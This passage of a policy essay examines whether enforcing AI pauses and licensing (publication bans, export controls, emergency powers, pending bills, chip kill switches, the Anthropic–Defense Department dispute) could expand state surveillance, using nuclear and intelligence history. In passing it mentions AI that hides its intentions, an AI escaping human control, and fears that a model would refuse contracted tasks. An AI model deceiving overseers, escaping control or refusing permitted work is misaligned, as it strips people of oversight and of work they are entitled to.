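In the United States, a law against publishing such a paper would face a serious constitutional challenge, because courts strongly presume that the government may not block publication in advance. The closest precedent that Scher and colleagues cite is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private person produced it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates the First Amendment. It might have ruled on the question after the government tried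 in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. American export rules also treated cryptography as a munition until 1996, and they still require a licence to share some technologies with foreigners inside the country.

The problem is smaller for companies than for universities. AI companies already keep many of their methods secret, so forbidding them to develop new ones would take away little that the public can now read. Governments also have more freedom to withhold research grants than to censor papers. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publication and funding because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. That could discourage a lot of research without any surveillance. But people could still publish anonymously, and to prevent this a government would have to review papers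 before publication or trace their authors afterwards.

The head of the treaty's technical body could also change the definition of the offence overnight, and researchers often can't tell beforehand whether an idea will make training much cheaper. Cautious people would therefore probably avoid a good deal of lawful work. They would also have trouble challenging the rule in court if the evidence for it was secret.

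### The argument that a lasting ban needs a police state

Barnett argues that an indefinite pause would get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, because more countries and eventually more individuals could build advanced AI. Barnett cites an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that 10²⁴ FLOP might eventually be enough to train a human-level system, and puts the 2023 price of that much compute at about $1 million. Whoever broke the ban could become immensely rich. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although the gains from being one are far smaller, so Barnett doubts that they could sustain a ban without something like a world government. That government would plausibly need a global police state to keep the ban going for more than a few decades. Barnett admits that this conclusion is uncertain and depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

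Monitoring could also spread through bureaucratic expansion, even if nobody trains AI at home. Regulators often extend their authority even when the technology they oversee is changing slowly, and no clear line separates AI from other software. The draft defines AI to include any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. It acknowledges that this definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude things like spellcheckers. An agency with that definition and a falling threshold could extend its authority over much of computing without a new law.

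The argument came up again at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He said that he had previously favoured narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years. His pause would exempt specialised systems, such as voice models and Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold. Companies could still sell access to existing models while making them more secure and helping to repair critical infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, replied that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

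Hodak's objection is weak for the first years of a pause like this one. The biggest training runs take place in enormous data centres, which governments can find without searching anyone's home. The objection becomes stronger if the pause is indefinite and meant to hold capability constant, because smaller runs would then become dangerous too. Hendrycks could avoid this problem by restricting only runs above a fixed number of FLOP, but models trained with less compute than that would continue to improve.

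Existing bans are some evidence against Barnett's conclusion. Barnett observes that many countries have had moratoriums on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes, and that these may never end. These moratoriums have lasted without a police state to monitor biologists. However, cloning a person doesn't make a country rich, and a cloning ban can survive an occasional violation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb. Scher and colleagues think an AI ban could not tolerate even one such failure, because a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. A government that believes this has a reason to keep searching even after it has caught most violators.

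The same belief would also make the ban easier to enforce. Barnett's comparison with tax havens assumes that building advanced AI is profitable. If a country's leaders expect it to kill them, they have no reason to cheat, and their researchers may report secret projects voluntarily. A ban would then need much less coercion than if most governments privately thought the danger was exaggerated and the profits were real. In 2023, Barnett found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract to justify a police state, but agreed that an imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state.

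### Ending the pause or abandoning it

Supporters of limits can reply that a pause does not have to be indefinite. If it lasts two years, threefold annual progress reduces the compute requirement by a factor of 9, and sixfold annual progress reduces it by a factor of 36. A government could set its thresholds low enough at the start to allow for either. If the pause lasts five years, the factors are 243 and 7,776, and a fixed threshold would no longer work without restrictions on research. A short pause therefore avoids most of the pressure to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think five years might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short, and they want governments to prepare for a pause lasting decades.

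A short pause could also leave the world worse off. *Pause For Thought*, an essay about a debate among AI safety writers, says few of them wanted a six-month pause because companies might need that long to prepare their next big training run anyway, and because the pause could create a "compute overhang". Chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are on hold, so capability may jump when the runs resume. The draft treaty could limit the overhang by capping annual chip production and restricting research, but this would add to the work of enforcement.

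Temporary measures may also become permanent. Barnett notes that Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 was supposed to last three months, but became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. The moratoriums on recombinant DNA research in 1974 and on experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 did end. Barnett expects an AI pause to resemble the German one, because nobody knows how to prove that a system that might be hiding its intentions is safe, and because fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities would make governments reluctant to lift the pause. An expiry date written into law would help, since the government would then have to win a vote to keep the measures in place. It would not settle what to do if researchers still had no proof of safety when the date arrived.

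Another reply is that states would drop a ban before they accepted tyranny. That seems right for a democracy facing an open choice. Voters who object to identity cards are unlikely to agree to cameras in their homes because of a training threshold. But the ban would probably expand through a series of small decisions, such as lowering the cluster limit from sixteen chips to eight or adding another research topic to the prohibited list. Each could look reasonable, and the legislature might never vote on the whole. The executive would also be reluctant to give up the information and powers it had gained, and a government that already watched its citizens closely would find the extra monitoring easy to add. Even where the reply holds, the ban would fail, which offers limited comfort to those who want it to last. Barnett likewise says that the police-state argument can count against either the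 feasibility of an indefinite pause or its desirability.

### Whether research limits could slow the trend enough

The formula can also be used to test the claim that restrictions on research would make all this unnecessary. Suppose the enforcer can tolerate a fall in the requirement from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, a factor of 100, and wants the ban to last twenty years. Progress must then average no more than a factor of 100^(1/20), or about 1.26, a year. Researchers would have to take nearly five years to make the gain they now make in one if the current rate is threefold a year, or nearly eight years if it is sixfold.

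A slowdown of that size is conceivable. Most researchers would stop if their employers, funders and journals stopped supporting the work, and the limits on compute would make it harder to test new methods at scale. The rates of three and six come from a period when companies were spending heavily to find improvements. But nobody has shown how much a ban would reduce those rates, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question for future research. AI that can do research might raise them.

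An average also hides the risk of a sudden jump from a single invention. Another improvement as large as the transformer's factor of 7.2 would use up more than eight of the twenty years at once. If a small group made such a discovery and kept it secret, the enforcer might not know that its threshold was out of date. Scher and colleagues hope that examining the medium-sized training runs the treaty still permits would reveal some of this progress, but people who have broken the research ban have a strong reason not to submit their methods for inspection.

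## Powers to license, block and shut down AI work

To enforce its limits on AI development, a state can refuse permission for a training run, cut a company off from its customers, order work to stop, or switch off the chips. Any of these powers could prevent a dangerous model, but they also give officials leverage. An AI company that loses its compute for a few months may also lose customers and researchers, and would concede a good deal to avoid that. Often officials would only have to hint that a decision might take a while, and if the company gave in, no court would ever review the case.

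American presidents have tried to use licensing against broadcasters. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon said on tape that its parent company would have trouble renewing its television licences. Over the next few months, groups that included some of Nixon's supporters challenged the licences of the company's Florida stations. The company kept the licences and the newspaper went on reporting, though its publisher, Katharine Graham, later put the legal costs at over $1 million. An AI company would probably be more vulnerable, because it would need a licence for its main product, while the *Post* needed none to print its newspaper.

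### Licences to train

Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors decide whether a medium-sized training run may go ahead. If an American agency refused, the company could normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. But an American court could not force a Chinese inspector to approve the run.

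The company would have trouble winning even against an American agency, because the evidence for refusing a licence would be a forecast of what the model could do. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to defer most to agencies when they make predictions at the frontiers of science.

Delay is even harder to challenge. Courts can order an agency to decide, but they usually allow it plenty of time, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. A law could let the company go ahead if the regulator missed a deadline. That would remove the leverage the regulator gets from delay, but an overworked regulator might then let a dangerous training run through. It might be safer to require the regulator to explain the delay to a judge once the deadline passes.

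### Export controls

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including Americans.

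Lutnick's department made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. According to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026), the government believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the letter as secret and issued without warning, and notes that the law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question.

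A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company can sue mainly on the grounds that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. It can also ask the head of the export-control bureau to reconsider, but in this case that official's superior had signed the letter. By contrast, adding a foreign company to the Entity List, the main export blacklist, takes a majority vote of a committee from several departments. Removing one takes a unanimous vote, so even this more careful procedure makes restrictions harder to lift than to impose.

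Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards. This could be an example of the power working well, since officials saw a danger, stopped it quickly and backed off once the company had dealt with it. But nobody outside could check the danger, and most courts could not have ruled within 18 days. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objects that the government improvised a de facto licensing regime from powers designed for other things, with no due process for the company, but takes no position on whether the order was wise. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

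### Sanctions and emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president much broader authority. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The executive can then freeze property and prohibit transactions in which a foreigner has any interest. An AI company with foreign investors, customers or suppliers has many such transactions. Courts can review a sanctions decision, but the government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. Congress can end the emergency by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.

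Sanctions can cripple an American organisation before the government proves any wrongdoing. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, while it investigated suspected links to Hamas. The assets had been frozen for three and a half years when a federal judge held in August 2009 that the freeze violated the Fourth Amendment and the charity's right to due process.

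The act does not let the president regulate the import or export of "informational materials", an exception that could matter a lot for AI. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception to block President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A research paper would probably qualify, and a company might argue that a model's weights do too, though courts have not settled the question.

Trump tested how far a president could stretch the act by using it to impose tariffs, which no president had done before 2025. He began in February of that year with goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration, and in April extended the tariffs to most of the world, citing trade deficits. In July he used the same emergency powers to impose a further 40 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, and his order gave the prosecution of Brazil's former president, Jair Bolsonaro, a political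 ally, as one of the reasons.

The Supreme Court has constrained the president in a field where courts usually defer. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, it held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The government complied, although Trump announced a new 10 per cent global tariff the same day under a trade law that limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

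Stopping the tariffs took a year, however. The Court of International Trade ruled against them in May 2025, but the government kept collecting them while it appealed, and had taken in well over $100 billion by the time it lost. The Treasury can refund that money with interest, but an AI company wrongly stopped for a year could not get back the development time it lost.

The ruling also has little effect on the powers an AI enforcer would want. The justices decided that permission to "regulate" imports does not include permission to tax them. They did not change the president's power to block transactions outright, and they did not decide whether the declared emergencies were genuine. A president who declared an emergency over foreign AI development and froze a company's dealings with foreign chip suppliers would be much closer to using the act in the ordinary way than Trump was with his tariffs.

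### Orders to halt, and the three bills in Congress

An order to halt a dangerous training run has to be fast, which leaves little time for a hearing beforehand. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, has the most detailed answer to this problem. The July text is in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), though Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it. That text covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of such a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a present or impending risk that the model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

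The process would have two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, effective as soon as the developer receives it. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

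The developer can demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. The July text also keeps the government from prolonging a provisional order through delay. If the developer requests a hearing in time, the Secretary can't issue a final order without ruling on the request, and the provisional order expires after 45 days regardless. The Secretary can't simply issue another one on the same facts.

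There are still gaps. The Secretary rules on challenges to the Secretary's own orders, an order can be renewed any number of times, and only final orders have to be published, although Congress would receive all of them. An order may also restrict use by "particular persons or categories of persons". That could keep a model from a terrorist group without cutting off everyone else, but a hostile Secretary could try to use it against a newspaper or an opposition campaign.

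According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another letter like the one in June if officials gave the same reason for it. They might still use export controls by citing foreign policy instead. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the procedure would do little about a dangerous project run by the government.

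*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals that appeared in the following months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

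| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Developers file a statement and pay a fee, but need no approval (July text) | Government approval before release | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Who tests models | Private organisations that the government licenses | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
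| Grounds for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk, with written findings for a final order | Refusal of approval | Unacceptable danger; emergency orders for serious and immediate danger |
| Speed | At once, for up to 45 days before a final order (July text) | Approval has to come before release | Emergency orders available almost immediately after enactment; most other measures after 18 months |
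| Appeal | Expedited hearing, then federal court (July text) | Hashim and colleagues give no procedure | The sponsors promise due process |

The SAFE draft gives officials the most discretion. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. These limits directly address the danger of AI that improves itself. But there is no agreed measure of capability growth, so a company would negotiate with the regulator almost continuously while evaluators from the same government worked in its offices. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't say who would hear an appeal.

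Private auditors would put some distance between the executive and the companies. Bullock worries that under a similar scheme in Illinois, auditors paid by the companies will compete to be lenient. Government evaluators avoid that problem but remove that distance. As a compromise, FRONTIER would have the government license private auditors and write rules on their conflicts of interest, which would give the executive some indirect influence over them.

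### Chips that stop working

All the powers above depend on somebody obeying an order. Chip makers could instead build chips that enforce the order themselves, either by responding to a remote shutdown signal or by requiring a licence that expires. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, described the second design in 2024 and called it offline licensing. The regulator uses a secret key to sign a licence for a certain number of operations on a particular chip. The chip checks the signature, counts down the operations as it performs them, and stops or slows when none are left, until its owner loads a new licence. The chip doesn't need an internet connection to do this.

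An H100 performs about 10²¹ FLOP in thirty days of training. If each licence covered that much, every chip in the country would need a new licence about once a month. Software could issue the licences automatically, and most owners would notice nothing.

Chips that stop working without a valid key would help enforce an international ban. Smuggled chips would shut down by themselves, so the enforcer would have less need to raid or bomb a data centre in another country. But the same key would also work on chips in Ohio. Whoever controlled it could slow a company down within a month, or possibly within seconds using a remote signal, without presenting evidence to anyone.

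Expiring licences also make it harder for a company to get relief in court. A judge can suspend a shutdown order and let the company carry on, but if an official fails to renew a licence, the judge has to make the government issue a new one before the old one runs out. The official may not even have refused, because a technical fault or a missing form can also hold up a renewal. A law could reduce this problem by making licences last long enough for a court to act, but every extra month would also give a violator another month of computing. Splitting control of the keys between several parties could also help.

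The power to shut down AI chips remotely is still mostly hypothetical, because chips already in use generally lack a kill switch. Chipmakers also have good reasons to resist adding one. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and shouldn't have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. An enforcing state that took this warning seriously might leave kill switches out of its own military chips. If it then shut down the chips that had them, its executive would have the only working AI in the country.

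### The case of Anthropic and the Defense Department

The fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) is the best recent evidence of how an American administration treats an AI company that refuses its demands. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute that followed, based on the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic refused.

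Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March the department made a narrower formal decision. It declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems or spy through them, and ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

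Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In August, Lin issued a final ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

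The appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

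There is a reasonable case for the government, since an army should not have to rely on a supplier that may decide during a war which missions its software will perform, and any customer may take its business elsewhere. But the department could have ended the contract without declaring the company a security risk, and the disputed uses included surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's terms were a small private check on the executive, and one federal court has found that officials broke the law by punishing the company for defending those terms.

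The courts' record in this case is mixed. A court granted an injunction within 23 days of the formal finding, which is quick, but it didn't restore Anthropic's position at the department because the second law still applied. The original 180 days ran out on 2 September, three weeks before the Washington court ruled. An executive with several overlapping powers can lose a case on one and carry on with another, so the FRONTIER Act's clause about an exclusive procedure is more important than it looks.

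A licensing authority could restrict a company more severely than this case shows. Anthropic lost a large customer and probably some of that customer's contractors, but it could still train models and sell them to everyone else.

### Ordinary licensing and security agencies

Governments license many kinds of dangerous work without becoming tyrannies. An American airline needs a certificate to fly, a drug company needs approval to sell a new medicine, and a power company needs a licence to run a reactor. Critics usually complain that such regulators are too close to the industries they oversee. The Federal Aviation Administration let the Boeing 737 Max keep flying for three days after its second fatal crash in March 2019, while most other countries were grounding it. Supporters of AI regulation worry more about this weakness than about despotism. A September 2026 letter to the Senate, published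 by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), argues that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and that the government has to set binding standards for them.

Some of the checks on these older regulators would be hard to copy for AI. They deal with many companies under published standards, so a company can show that it was treated worse than its competitors. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI, and a rule that sounds general may apply to just one. Aviation also has a separate body for appeals, the National Transportation Safety Board. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline can ask the board to review whether there was one, and the board has five days to answer. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Secretary who issues the order also rules on the first challenge to it.

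Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because its first US regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, licensed reactors while also promoting them and making bombs. Congress broke it up in 1974, largely because people had stopped trusting it to judge the safety of an industry it was promoting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. These protections have weakened, since Trump dismissed a commissioner in June 2025 without giving a cause.

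Some US AI policy gives, or would give, security agencies a role in overseeing AI. Bullock describes a White House order that put the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, in charge of a voluntary programme to test frontier models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

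Security agencies have a decent claim to run AI licensing. They know more about cyberattacks and foreign theft than the Commerce Department does, and they can act on classified intelligence. But that secrecy makes their decisions hard to contest, and judges are reluctant to second-guess them. The agencies also want to use the models themselves. If Hegseth's department had issued Anthropic's training licences in February 2026, it could have made unrestricted military use a condition of the next licence, and Anthropic would have risked the whole company by refusing.

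Congress could let the security agencies test models and give advice while a civilian department made the decision. This would help against an agency seeking more power, but much less against a president, who can dismiss the heads of both.

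## What nuclear secrecy and mass surveillance did to American checks and balances

The United States has twice given its executive exceptional powers over something that seemed too dangerous for ordinary law. In 1946 Congress put nuclear weapons, nuclear materials and knowledge of both under federal control. During the Cold War, and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001, intelligence agencies collected private communications on a huge scale. Enough time has passed to see which powers the executive gained in each case and which of them Congress and the courts later took back.

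### The nuclear monopoly

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further than the AI bills now before Congress. It made the federal government the owner of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. A five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission managed the material and the plants. The FBI had to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of the commission's employees. Anyone who passed on nuclear secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

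The act made "restricted data" secret by default. This category covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the commission released it. A physicist with no government job could therefore commit a crime by publishing an idea. The draft treaty's ban on AI research would put a computer scientist with a new training method in much the same position.

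The government also used security clearances to settle a policy dispute. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to withdraw his clearance, a day before his consulting contract ran out. The FBI had tapped his telephone and told the commission's chairman what Oppenheimer was discussing with his lawyers. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died. An AI enforcer that kept files on researchers could likewise use them to remove an expert who disagreed with it.

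The government later gave up some of this power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence and see the restricted data they needed, and in 1964 Congress let them own nuclear fuel. Companies that wanted to sell electricity had a reason to lobby for both changes. Nobody with comparable influence wanted to publish weapon designs, and the restricted-data rule is still law. AI companies would presumably lobby to recover the right to train and sell models, but it is less clear who would lobby for an academic's right to publish an algorithm.

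### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training who had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction against the magazine. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to nuclear war, whereas wrongly ruling for the government would only restrict the press. A judge could apply the same reasoning to almost any paper that officials described as a step towards superintelligence.

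The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had pieced together much of the same information. The government dropped its case because the secret was already out, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

The government may have a stronger reason to censor AI research than this precedent suggests. Morland's readers still needed plutonium and a large industrial base to build a bomb, while someone who reads about a way to train AI with far less computing power might need only a few dozen chips.

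### Launch authority

The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a civilian check on the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army was told not to drop another atomic bomb on Japan without President Truman's express authority. Truman wanted to prevent generals from treating the bomb as an ordinary weapon, and a 1948 policy paper confirmed that the decision to use it belonged to the president.

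Presidential control of nuclear weapons has become the most extreme concentration of power in American government. A president can order a nuclear attack without the consent of Congress, a court or even the defence secretary. Officers may refuse an unlawful order, and launch crews work in pairs so that nobody can fire a missile alone. These precautions guard against illegal or fake orders, but not against a lawful order that is a terrible idea. Congress has held few hearings on launch authority, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing in 2017 was its first on the subject in 41 years. Bills to forbid a nuclear first strike without a declaration of war have not passed.

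The usual justification for leaving nuclear decisions with one person is speed, because a Russian missile could arrive in about half an hour. That argument is much weaker for most AI enforcement. A forbidden training run takes weeks or months, and an official who finds one can usually wait a few hours for a judge. The exception would be an AI system already escaping human control or attacking infrastructure. If lawmakers wrote the general rules to fit that exception, they would repeat the step that gave one person control of nuclear decisions.

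### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, one of the strongest legislative checks Congress has ever had. It had nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each chamber's nine could belong to one party. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers. Its members served for years and its staff had security clearances, so they often knew more about the programme than the officials who testified. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged it probably the most powerful congressional committee in American history.

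Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could stop the executive from hiding things from it, which is good evidence that a legislature can oversee a highly secret technology. However, the committee mostly used its power to push for a bigger nuclear program. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and its members backed nuclear submarines and wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to develop reactors faster. They shared the executive's enthusiasm and kept the same secrets from the rest of Congress. By the 1970s, the committee's critics regarded it as part of the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it in 1977, three years after breaking up the commission, and divided its work among several committees.

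A similar committee for AI would be most useful against an executive with a secret project. It would be less useful if its members also wanted the project, which is likely if they believe the country is in a race with China.

### Garry Wills's "Bomb Power"

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that nuclear weapons changed the whole American constitution in practice. On this account, presidents learned from the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, that they could run an enormous programme in secret. It cost about $2 billion, and only a handful of congressional leaders knew what the money was for. After the war, the president's sole control of the bomb and the constant possibility of attack made the wartime emergency permanent. Protecting the bomb then required clearances, foreign bases, covert operations and more secrecy. Congress lacked the information to object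 and gradually gave up its powers, including the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. Wills traces the claims of unchecked authority that George W. Bush's lawyers made after 2001 to the same system.

The main difficulty in isolating the bomb's effect on checks and balances is that it arrived together with the Cold War. Congress set up the CIA and the National Security Council in 1947 largely because of the Soviet Union, which did not test a bomb until 1949. A permanent rivalry with Moscow might have produced most of the same institutions without nuclear weapons. Presidents had also taken extraordinary powers before the bomb existed. Lincoln suspended habeas corpus during the Civil War, and in 1942 Franklin Roosevelt authorised the removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes on the West Coast.

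Congress and the courts also resisted presidential power. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. In 1973 Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto, and a year later the threat of impeachment drove him from office. Presidents have often evaded the War Powers Resolution, which supports Wills's case, but Congress would not have passed it if it had stopped trying to limit presidential power. Wills is convincing on secrecy and launch authority, where the link to the bomb is direct, but the claim that the bomb produced the rest of the modern presidency is much harder to support.

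The nuclear comparison is misleading for AI in two ways. First, advanced AI might let a president read opponents' messages or run a government department without its staff, which a hydrogen bomb can't do. The danger could therefore be greater than the nuclear record suggests in an exempt-enforcer regime, where the enforcer may build AI beyond everyone else's limits. Second, the danger could be smaller in a binding regime, because the president would police the restricted AI without having it, whereas the United States has always had its own nuclear weapons while policing them.

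### Surveillance before 1978

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated three decades of domestic spying. It found that from the end of the Second World War until 1975, three telegraph companies secretly gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of millions of telegrams. Between 1953 and 1973 the CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters and built an index of about 1.5 million names. The FBI at one point had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It also tried to destroy Martin Luther King, and in 1964 sent him an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself.

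The committee concluded that the executive had improperly spied on people for their political views without any genuine security concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Much of the spying had begun with a narrower purpose. The telegram programme started as a search for foreign governments' messages. In the 1960s, other agencies began giving the NSA the names of American civil-rights and anti-war activists to look for in the same material. The NSA didn't need a new system for this because it was already receiving the telegrams. Officials would be similarly tempted to use an AI enforcer's register of chips and cloud customers for political surveillance.

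Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). It required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, and to show probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. The law shifted power to the court from presidents, who had previously claimed that they could order such wiretaps alone.

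The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. By the end of 2012 it had rejected about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications. Critics call it a rubber stamp, but its presiding judge replied in 2013 that the court had required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications over a three-month period. Government lawyers also presumably don't submit cases they expect to lose. Still, a secret court can make officials careful about individual requests and fail to resist an entire programme, as happened after 2001.

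### Bulk collection and its partial end

After the September 11 attacks, the Bush administration began collecting communications outside FISA because it considered the law's procedures too burdensome. Newspapers exposed part of the programme in 2005, and the administration then asked the FISA court for permission. In January 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service, the court let the government decide which people it had probable cause to target. In May the court reversed this and required its own approval for each target. The administration complained of an "intelligence gap", and Congress legalised the programme the president had started without permission, first temporarily in August 2007 and then with a longer-lasting act in 2008.

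The NSA had also been collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. From 2006 the FISA court approved this under a law that let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that everyone's records were relevant because the useful ones were somewhere among them. An enforcer could make the same argument for collecting every cloud customer's records to find the few hiding a training run.

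The ordinary checks on this programme failed for years. In February 2013 the Supreme Court voted five to four to dismiss a challenge to the 2008 law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had monitored them. In March Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was false but could not legally say why. In June Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the programme.

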